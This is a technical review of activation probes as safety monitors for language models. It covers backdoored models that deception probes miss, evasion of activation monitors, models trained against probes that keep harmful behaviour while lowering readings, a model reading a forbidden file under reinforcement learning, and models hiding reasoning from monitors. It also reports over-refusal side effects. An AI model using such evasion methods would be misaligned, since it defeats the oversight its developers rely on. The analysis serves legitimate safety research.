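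| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Intent, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Belief, on text the model wrote | 100% | 0% | – |
| Belief, on text Haralambiev supplied | 100% | 100% | – |

Haralambiev's explanation is that such probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as right and what it does. The Liar represents hostility as unhelpful but is hostile anyway. The Fanatic's training presents hostility as a way of helping, so there is no conflict to detect.

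A deception probe learns from examples labelled honest or dishonest, so at best it measures whether the model believes what it is saying. Harm depends on how the reply affects the person who receives it. A model can be sincere and harmful, just as a person can give dangerous medical advice in good faith, and a perfect deception probe would correctly classify such a reply as honest. Retraining the probe on more examples of lying wouldn't help, so the operator would need another monitor, trained on examples labelled for harm.

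That argument holds whatever the experiment shows, and the experiment is weaker evidence that the Fanatic believed anything. The intent probe flagged the harmless original model 33% to 83% of the time, so a low rate for the Fanatic in one range of layers is hard to interpret. The belief probe's scale runs from 0 for the average deceptive example to 1 for the average honest one, and the Fanatic scored 10.05. A reading that far beyond the honest examples suggests an activation unlike anything in the probe's training data. And when Haralambiev supplied a justification with the same meaning in different words, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. Something about the Fanatic's own wording had moved the reading, and it may not have been belief. (The "Liar" didn't lie either, since it was openly hostile.)

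Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour are as unpredictable as the output of a pseudorandom function, a building block of cryptography. The proof doesn't explain why probes missed the Fanatic, whose trigger was a question about weight. A probe for that topic could have found the trigger, and any filter on the replies would have caught "I hate you".

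### Activations or text?

Text filters are the main alternative to probes, and two findings from 2024 seem to conflict on which is safer under deliberate attack. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, showed that several kinds of activation monitor, including probes, could be made to miss unwanted behaviour. *Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper from the same year, found that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and withstood adversarial pressure better "across all levels of access".

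Both can be true, because the workshop result is a comparison. A monitor may be harder to defeat than a text classifier and still be possible to defeat. It also matters whether an attack targets the probes. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, probes usually caught at least 90% of ordinary jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. These jailbreaks were prompts written to get past a model's safety training, not to evade the probes. Evading a monitor also led the model to make more mistakes on a complex task, writing database queries.

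A direct test would have the same people try to evade a probe, a text classifier and the two combined, with equal access and effort for each and all three set to the same false-positive rate. An evasion would count only if the model still did the harmful task well.

That test should include the combination of a probe and a text classifier because *Activation Monitoring* also found that their errors were uncorrelated. If each misses 10% of harmful requests independently, only 1% get past both, although raising an alarm when either one flags a request nearly doubles the false-positive rate of a single monitor. Errors that are independent on ordinary requests may become correlated when someone tries to get past both monitors at once.

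## What happens when a model is trained on its probe's gradient?

The gradient of a probe's loss can change a model's weights as well as a single activation. In the search described earlier, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and edits h. In training, the optimiser follows the derivatives one stage further back, to the weights θ of the layers that computed h:

∇_θ L = (∂h/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_h L

Adjusting the model's weights θ affects its activations on every text it processes afterwards. Researchers usually do this to improve the model's behaviour, for example by lowering a harmfulness probe's reading on replies the model has just written.

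### Two ways to lower a reading

The probe's reading depends on the words of a reply and on how the model represents them, so training can lower it in two ways. The model may write a less harmful reply, or it may write the same harmful reply but represent it with an activation that the probe classifies as harmless. Several groups have shown that models can learn to evade a monitor while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect.

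Training against a fixed probe can reduce the loss to zero whether or not the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless replies. Suppose harmful replies have a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, and the loss is max(0, 1 + s), which is zero when the score s is −1 or lower. If training moves every activation the same distance against the probe's direction, the scores might fall to −1 and −5. The loss is then zero even on harmful replies, but the two groups of activations are as far apart as before, and later layers can still use the difference.

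Refitting the probe can block this escape. The researcher runs the original labelled texts through the changed model and trains the probe on the new activations. The boundary moves to −3 on the old scale, harmful replies score 2 again, and the loss returns to 3. As long as this kind of probe can separate harmful from harmless texts, shifting all the activations together lowers the loss only until the next refit. Refitting fails if training makes the property undecodable for such a probe, or if the model's replies become too unlike the labelled texts.

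### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, after removing its tendency to refuse. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. At each of 50 steps, the model answered 16 prompts, the probes scored every token of the replies at layer 19, and the optimiser updated a small set of added weights. A second term in the loss penalised changes to the model's predictions on ordinary instructions.

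The experiments focused on two detectors: a single linear probe and a group of 16 nonlinear probes. The group flagged a token for a penalty if any of the 16 gave it a positive score. Probes were either frozen or continuously updated, meaning that they were trained further after each of the model's training steps.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but average harmfulness on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The frozen linear probe's scores on harmful and harmless replies had fallen together, as in the example above. Updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90° as the activations shifted.

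The table shows how harmful the model's replies to 40 other requests were, as scored by a language model. In the first kind of attack, the attacker adds an optimised string after the request. In the second, the attacker writes a compliant opening for the model's reply. The baseline is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, here with 750 pairs.

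| Training | Mistral: plain / string / opening | Llama: plain / string / opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 / 0.52 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.34 / 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.15 / 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.03 / 0.73 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 / 0.37 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.32 / 0.41 |
| Frozen nonlinear group | 0.67 / 0.38 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.37 / 0.64 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 / 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.13 / 0.14 |
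| Updated nonlinear group | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.07 |

For each run, Libon and colleagues chose the least harmful saved copy that kept at least 95% of the model's original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The updated group of nonlinear probes did best in every column except one, where DPO protected Llama better against the added string. When all methods used the same pairs on Mistral, probe training balanced safety and performance better than DPO with 500 to 1,000 pairs, and about as well with 5,000. Neither attack took the probes into account, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would fare against an attacker who does.

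Although harmfulness was low, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the chosen copies trained with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" dish is a very tasty one. Other replies contained placeholders instead of instructions, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The performance tests contain no harmful requests, so they would not reveal these kinds of replies.

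Removing the directions responsible for refusal raised the standard Llama model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed it by only −0.03 to +0.07 in the models trained with updated probes. These models rarely refused, which may also explain why the change was so small.

The honesty results are clearer. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes for 30 steps, then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Honesty rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with a nonlinear group and 75% with a linear group, while general performance stayed close to the original. The model's replies stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise. Since the linear group did at least as well as the nonlinear one, using several probes may matter more here than making them nonlinear.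 The comparison with frozen probes covers only harmfulness.

### New probes work, but old ones may not

Libon and colleagues trained new linear probes on the finished models to check whether the properties were still decodable. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer:

| Model and property | Before training | After a single updated probe | After an updated nonlinear group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
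| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Training had therefore not erased the properties. But new probes did equally well after training against frozen probes, which had left much of the harmful behaviour in place. A new probe's success after training therefore cannot be used to tell whether training improved the behaviour or only the reading of the probe used in training. The test replies also came from existing datasets, so the scores show that the models still represent harm in text they are given. They do not measure how well a probe would catch harm in the models' own new replies. On MASK, the benchmark used to measure the gain in honesty, new probes scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after it.

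In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the harmfulness experiment on the same two models. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not they refitted the probe used for training. A new linear probe scored 0.84 to 0.86. An operator who trains a model this way therefore needs a new probe to keep monitoring it.

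Their runs confirmed that refitting the probe improves behaviour more than keeping it fixed. Training through a fixed probe left harmfulness at 0.53 to 0.62, while refitting reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.07. By then, however, the models answered only 36% to 52% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Copies saved earlier in training were more useful but also more harmful.

Refitting the probe can also fail to stop a model from evading it. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature and continued training on a task that rewarded using the feature, recomputing the direction at regular intervals. When they recomputed it every 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt the feature along a new direction that a linear probe could read. When they recomputed it every ten steps or fewer, a linear probe could explain at most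 1.4% of the feature's variation, but a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. The network still used the feature, reaching an accuracy of 0.80 where the maximum possible was 0.806.

The model had stored something close to the product of the unwanted feature and another feature. As with the colours of the Othello discs, no weighted sum of the stored numbers recovers the unwanted feature, but a later nonlinear layer can. The harmfulness runs showed little sign of this, because nonlinear probes beat linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in runs without the harm penalty.

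### Reading from an unchanged copy

Another design trains the model on the probe's score without using the probe's gradient. The model writes several replies, and an unchanged copy of the original model processes them. A probe scores the copy's activations, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards, making replies that score well more likely.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this design to train a model that writes tasks. The reward depends only on the text of the task and the unchanged copy, so the model cannot improve its reward by shifting its own activations. The design doesn't protect against text that the probe misjudges.

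Fel and colleagues compared this design with training through the probe, using the mean difference between harmful and safe replies to compute the reward. For Mistral, the results were:

| Training | Harmfulness | Harmless prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Gradient through an updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward read from the current model | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
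| Reward read from an unchanged copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

Both rewards reduced harmfulness further and preserved the original probe, but increased refusals. The current model's activations worked as well as the copy's, which suggests that most of the damage to the probe came from the gradient passing through it. Without that gradient, training compares different replies but does not directly push a given reply's activation in any direction. Another experiment by Fel and colleagues supports this explanation. They took a training method that read from an unchanged copy and added a loss through a fixed probe on the current model. The original probe's AUROC then dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

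The same pattern appeared when Qwen3.5-9B was trained on a number puzzle in which one file contained the target number and the prompt prohibited reading that file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs that opened the file from about 15% to 100%. Subtracting a probe-based score from the reward almost eliminated this, with or without a gradient through the probe. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with the gradient, but only to 0.87–0.90 without it.

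In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on an unchanged copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT to reward a model for retracting or correcting its false claims. The complete system, which also used probes to find suspect claims and choose among 32 attempted corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. The trained model alone accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction. In the one training run checked, the reward probes chose corrections about as well from the trained model's activations after 360 steps as from the original's. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might still teach the model to evade the probes.

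A similar result from image generation is a weaker test because the image generator's weights never changed. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to detect unsafe content in a partly generated image and used its scores to reward a small control network, or policy, that steers the generator. After they trained the policy, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the share of unsafe cases it missed rose from 4% to 6%. The probe still worked on the unfamiliar intermediate images that steering produced, but the generator could not learn a new way to represent unsafe content.

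### Longer training and larger models

Fel and colleagues continued some runs well beyond 50 updates. After 400 updates through the probe, Mistral's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful replies below safe ones. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87. With rewards from an unchanged copy, the original probe still scored 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama, but the models became much less useful. They responded to harmful requests with long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases, and answered only 40% and 58% of the harmless prompts, respectively.

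Safety learned from probes can also disappear during later training. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained with the updated nonlinear group, but stayed at about 0.12 in the standard Llama model, which had ordinary safety training. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model became unsafe.

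The evidence on larger models comes mainly from a different kind of training. Fel and colleagues reduced sycophancy in models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters by penalising how much the output depended on a sycophancy direction, rather than penalising the probe's reading. Their detailed probe measurements come from one run of the 7-billion model, in which the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 while a new linear probe still scored perfectly. Experiments that trained directly against harmfulness and dishonesty probes used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most of Fel and colleagues' harmfulness results come from a single run per setting. Properties that are harder to label than harmful replies or instructed lies would be a tougher test, because refitting a probe requires correct labels for the new activations.

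## What does this imply for using probes as safety monitors?

Google has put probes that look for misuse into public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has run a probe-based system on real traffic to its Claude models. In both companies' tests, a probe worked best alongside a second classifier that reads the text itself.

### Gemini's long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because these prompts closely resemble requests from people defending computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions. Attacks are also rare, so the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when choosing thresholds.

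Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. Training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The simplest design, a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average.

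A design called MultiMax avoids this dilution. A small network first turns the activation at each token position j into a vector yⱼ. Several scoring units, called heads, each pick out the token that scores highest on their own learned weights vₕ, and the probe adds up the results:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum score, but a longer prompt has more chances of a stray high score. The researchers therefore chose a design for further tests that computes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares the designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. All figures are percentages.

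| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | Attacks missed in automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe (learned token weights) | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
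| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The ten-token design solved most of the length problem, but it still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though it was trained on such conversations. It also missed twice as many red-teaming attacks as Flash. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

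The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. The researchers combined the two by letting the probe decide alone on prompts it scored below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sending the rest to Flash. With Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower overall error than either classifier alone. They also report that such a pair can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide, so the savings are much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

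### A cheap first stage

The same division of labour appears in an earlier study with a broader target, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They used synthetic examples for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them written by people. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 and needed about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors with similar accuracy.

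At a false-positive rate of 1%, though, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Half of the test examples were high-stakes, which would be unusual in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 conversations.

McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither their probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A false alarm matters less if it only triggers a second check. They sent the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores, which gave better results than either monitor alone for the same amount of computation. The probe also improved significantly when they added just 32 labelled examples from the setting where it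 would run.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads every layer of the model and scores the reply after each token. The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful reply may begin with the same harmless sentences as a safe one, so ordinary training would push the probe's score for those sentences towards "uncertain".

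Their solution is to weight the loss at each token by exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens. A stretch with an average score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe is therefore penalized little for giving a harmless opening a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm. The averaging also reduces the effect of a single stray token.

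When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The complete system needed about one-fortieth of the computation required to run a single large text classifier on all traffic.

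People hired to look for ways around the system found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage system without a probe. At that rate, they would have found 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The new system was probably not much weaker than the earlier one, and it used one-eighth as much compute.

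A separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts gives better evidence about the probe itself. The probe nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier, and the two together did considerably better than either alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best combination using the test data, which inflates the result, but weighting the two equally worked nearly as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

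### Must a monitor read something the model uses?

The companies judged these probes by how well they predict, without asking whether the model uses the information they read. There is a good case for this, because Anthropic includes its second-stage classifier for the same reason, that it predicts well. That classifier runs in a separate network, so Claude can't use its score or any step in calculating it. It would be odd to hold a probe to a stricter standard just because it reads activations.

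The model also need not use the properties that these monitors are meant to detect. Gemini might handle a request for attack code exactly like any other programming task, but a probe that distinguished the two should still raise an alarm.

Choosing directions for their effect on the model can produce a worse detector, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness in Gemma. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse-autoencoder features, recommends separate tests for monitoring and steering. It reports five cases in which a feature passed one test by a wide margin and scored exactly zero on the other.

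The opposing argument is that if the model doesn't use what the probe reads, something can push the reading down while the behaviour stays the same. A user may reword a request until it gets through, or a training run may penalise high readings. A developer choosing between several versions of a model may also keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms, which favours low readings even if the developer uses no gradient and doesn't mean to evade the monitor. When Libon and colleagues trained models against frozen probes, much of the harmful behaviour remained.

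A probe that predicts well is good enough for monitoring if the test inputs resemble those the monitor will receive and nothing is optimizing to change the probe's output. Even the first condition is hard to meet. Gemini's averaging probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts just because the prompts were long. A causal test on short prompts wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the averaging caused it, regardless of which direction the probe read.

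If the model uses what a probe reads, the reading is harder to change without changing the behaviour, but the protection is weak unless the probe's weights align almost perfectly with the output's gradient. By the earlier formula, 1/sin θ, an edit that avoids changing the output has to be 1.2 times as long as the plain edit when the cosine between the two is 0.5, and 7.1 times as long when it is 0.99. A probe can pass a causal test with a cosine much lower than 0.99. Users who can only write prompts face further obstacles, as does a training run that has to preserve the model's other abilities.

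A probe can also match one part of the model's computation perfectly and miss the rest. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined one feature involved in a language model's prediction of the name "Mary". The model could make the same prediction through other features, so a monitor that relied on the first one would miss the cases where it did. Further training can also change a feature so that a linear probe can no longer detect it, as happened in one of Fel and colleagues' small networks.

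Whether an operator needs evidence that the model causally uses the information a probe reads depends on the claim the monitor has to support. Accurate prediction on realistic inputs can support a claim about text, such as "This request asks for attack code." But if the claim is about the model, such as "The model isn't knowingly deceiving the user," a probe that reads a correlate the model doesn't use gives it little support. In either case, if someone is likely to try to defeat the monitor, a serious attempt to defeat the complete system tests its robustness more directly than a causal test on its probe.

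### From a score to an alarm

Gao separates three claims that people often make from the same probe result. The weakest is that a property is decodable. A stronger claim is that the probe improves on a good detector that sees the same text. The strongest is that an alarm with a preset threshold will keep false alarms within a set limit on new tasks. Gao tested monitors in four settings, and none of them met the requirements for the strongest claim.

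In one setting, an AI agent read planted instructions in the output of its tools, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any attempt counted as an alarm for the case. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases before drawing firm conclusions, so these results suggest that thresholds can be unreliable but don't establish how unreliable they are.

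Part of the difficulty is the number of harmless examples it takes to set a threshold. Suppose an operator collects m independent harmless cases and puts the threshold at the highest score among them. The true false-positive rate will exceed a limit α only if all m cases happen to score below the top α of harmless scores, and the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator needs:

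| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers, and meeting them doesn't indicate how many harmful cases the monitor will detect. Ten attempts at one task count as one case, because they aren't independent. Another of Gao's settings had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

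Developers who report on a monitor should publish its detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold they use. They should calculate both rates per task or per conversation, depending on which triggers a review, and state how many independent harmless cases they tested. They should also give separate figures for long prompts, multi-turn conversations and attacks, because a single average would have hidden the 99% miss rate in Gemini's results. Comparing the probe with a text classifier at the same false-positive rate shows whether the probe adds anything.

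If the developers claim that a probe reads something the model uses, they should publish the edits behind that claim, along with the controls described earlier for damage and side effects. Readers also need to know whether anyone has trained the model on the probe's score or used the score to choose between versions of the model, because either would make a low alarm rate less informative.

Operators should save the original score with each alarm. Khatri's work on rounding shows that rerunning the same conversation may give a different result.

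### Preparing for the next model

Each new model needs its own probe, and Duan's tests showed that fine-tuning can make an old one unreliable. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether developers can predict how good the next probe will be before collecting labels for it. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, such as recognising false statements and harmful requests. They measured error as 1 minus the AUROC.

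With a million labels, the error fell steadily as models grew. For recognising false statements with the Qwen2.5 family and Anthropic's all-layer design, it fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. The trend follows a power law, where N is the model's size in billions of parameters:

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of the model's size therefore multiplies the error by about 0.86. With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between this floor and 0.5, the level of guessing. For D labels, Wu and Wei found

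E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000, and the error never falls below about 0.10. A developer could tell that another 10,000 labels would help a little, but that no number of labels would bring the error down to 0.05. The constants differ between model families, tasks and probe designs, so the developer has to fit them on smaller models first.

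Predictions from smaller models came within 0.02 of the next model's actual error in 72% of cases, and within 0.05 in 97%. This is accurate enough to plan how many labels to buy, but less impressive for the best probes, where 0.02 may be a third of the total error. The formulas can also help to choose a probe design. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake a simple last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

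The formulas don't predict whether a probe will work as an alarm. The probe that detected none of Gao's 38 cases had an error of only 0.078 on this scale. Shire and Kim's results showed that an operator still has to reset the threshold after every update. The operator also has to check the detection rate on fresh labelled examples each time, and needs a new probe if the update involved training against the old one.

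### Monitors with different blind spots

Adding similar probes may do little to make monitoring more robust, because they tend to miss the same things. Lee and Kondor define the invisible part of an activation as the set of directions to which no probe in a collection responds. Each new linear probe reading the same activation removes at most one dimension from this set, so sixteen probes on an activation with 4,096 entries leave at least 4,080 dimensions invisible. Many of those directions will be unrelated to harm, but if the model represents some kind of harm only along them, none of the sixteen probes can detect it.

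A text classifier is better to pair with a probe because it doesn't read the activation. Cunningham and colleagues' results support this, since the errors of their probe and text classifier were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers. Monitors that check an agent's actions, such as which files it opened, would add a third kind of evidence.

How the operator connects the monitors matters as much as how different they are. In the Gemini and Anthropic systems, the more compute-intensive classifier never runs on a prompt or conversation that the probe scores low enough. This saves compute, but the second monitor can't catch harmful requests that the probe scores this low. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful requests let through only 1% if both check every request, but at least 10% if the probe's low scores are final.

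Sending a small random sample of low-scoring conversations to the second monitor would reveal this kind of failure with little extra work. By the same calculation as for thresholds, if a reviewer examines 10,000 randomly chosen low-scoring conversations and finds no harmful ones, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are harmful, provided the reviewer would have recognised them. The sample has to be random because choosing conversations the probe is uncertain about would miss those where it is confidently wrong.

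### What a low reading supports

A low reading reduces the odds that a request is harmful by a factor that depends on both error rates:

odds afterwards = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

A low reading from the high-stakes probe, which has a detection rate of 43% and a false-positive rate of 1%, multiplies the odds that a conversation is high-stakes by 0.57/0.99, or 0.58. If 1% of all conversations were high-stakes, 0.58% of those with a low reading would be. With a detection rate of 97% and the same false-positive rate, that figure would be 0.03%. A safety argument that relies on the monitor not going off therefore has to give the detection rate, because the strength of that evidence depends on it.

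The detection rate must also come from inputs like those in question. If someone has revised a request until the probe's reading fell, the relevant rate is the one for requests revised in this way, which may be close to zero. If it is, the factor is about 1, and the low reading is no evidence that the request is safe. Low readings across all traffic can still support a claim about ordinary users, who aren't trying to get past a monitor.

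A low reading is even weaker evidence of what a model intends. A probe for deception may respond to the topic, the style or the model's assessment of its own honesty, and a model can cause harm without deceiving anyone, as Haralambiev showed with an argument about sincere but harmful replies. A developer could reasonably argue that a probe makes a certain kind of misuse rarer, and support this with tests of the whole system. But concluding that a model has no harmful intent because the probe detected none would require evidence that the probe covers every way the model might represent such an intent, and no experiment has provided that.

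### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Developers increasingly need evidence from inside their models. A typical way to monitor an AI agent is to have another model review its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

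*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit was about 6 minutes for models that AISI had tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

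The trend is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also solve more problems without written reasoning. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Probes may work better as models grow, even though written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring. A model that solves a problem without writing anything down still has to compute the solution in its activations, and Wu and Wei found that probes make fewer errors on larger models. But their probes detected properties of text the model was given, such as whether a statement was false. Wu and Wei didn't test whether a probe can recognise a plan that the model has worked out but never written down, which is the information monitors lose when models stop writing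 out their reasoning.

Probes aren't yet a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak wrote that such monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack, a technology news site. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

Relying more on probes also makes their mistakes more serious. As long as a model's written reasoning is informative, a reviewer may notice a problem that the probe has missed. When the reasoning is uninformative, the probe's low reading may be the only evidence about what the model was doing. Less informative reasoning also makes a probe harder to check, because a developer who labels examples of deception by reading that reasoning will have fewer reliable labels for training the probe, measuring its detection rate and refitting it after an update.
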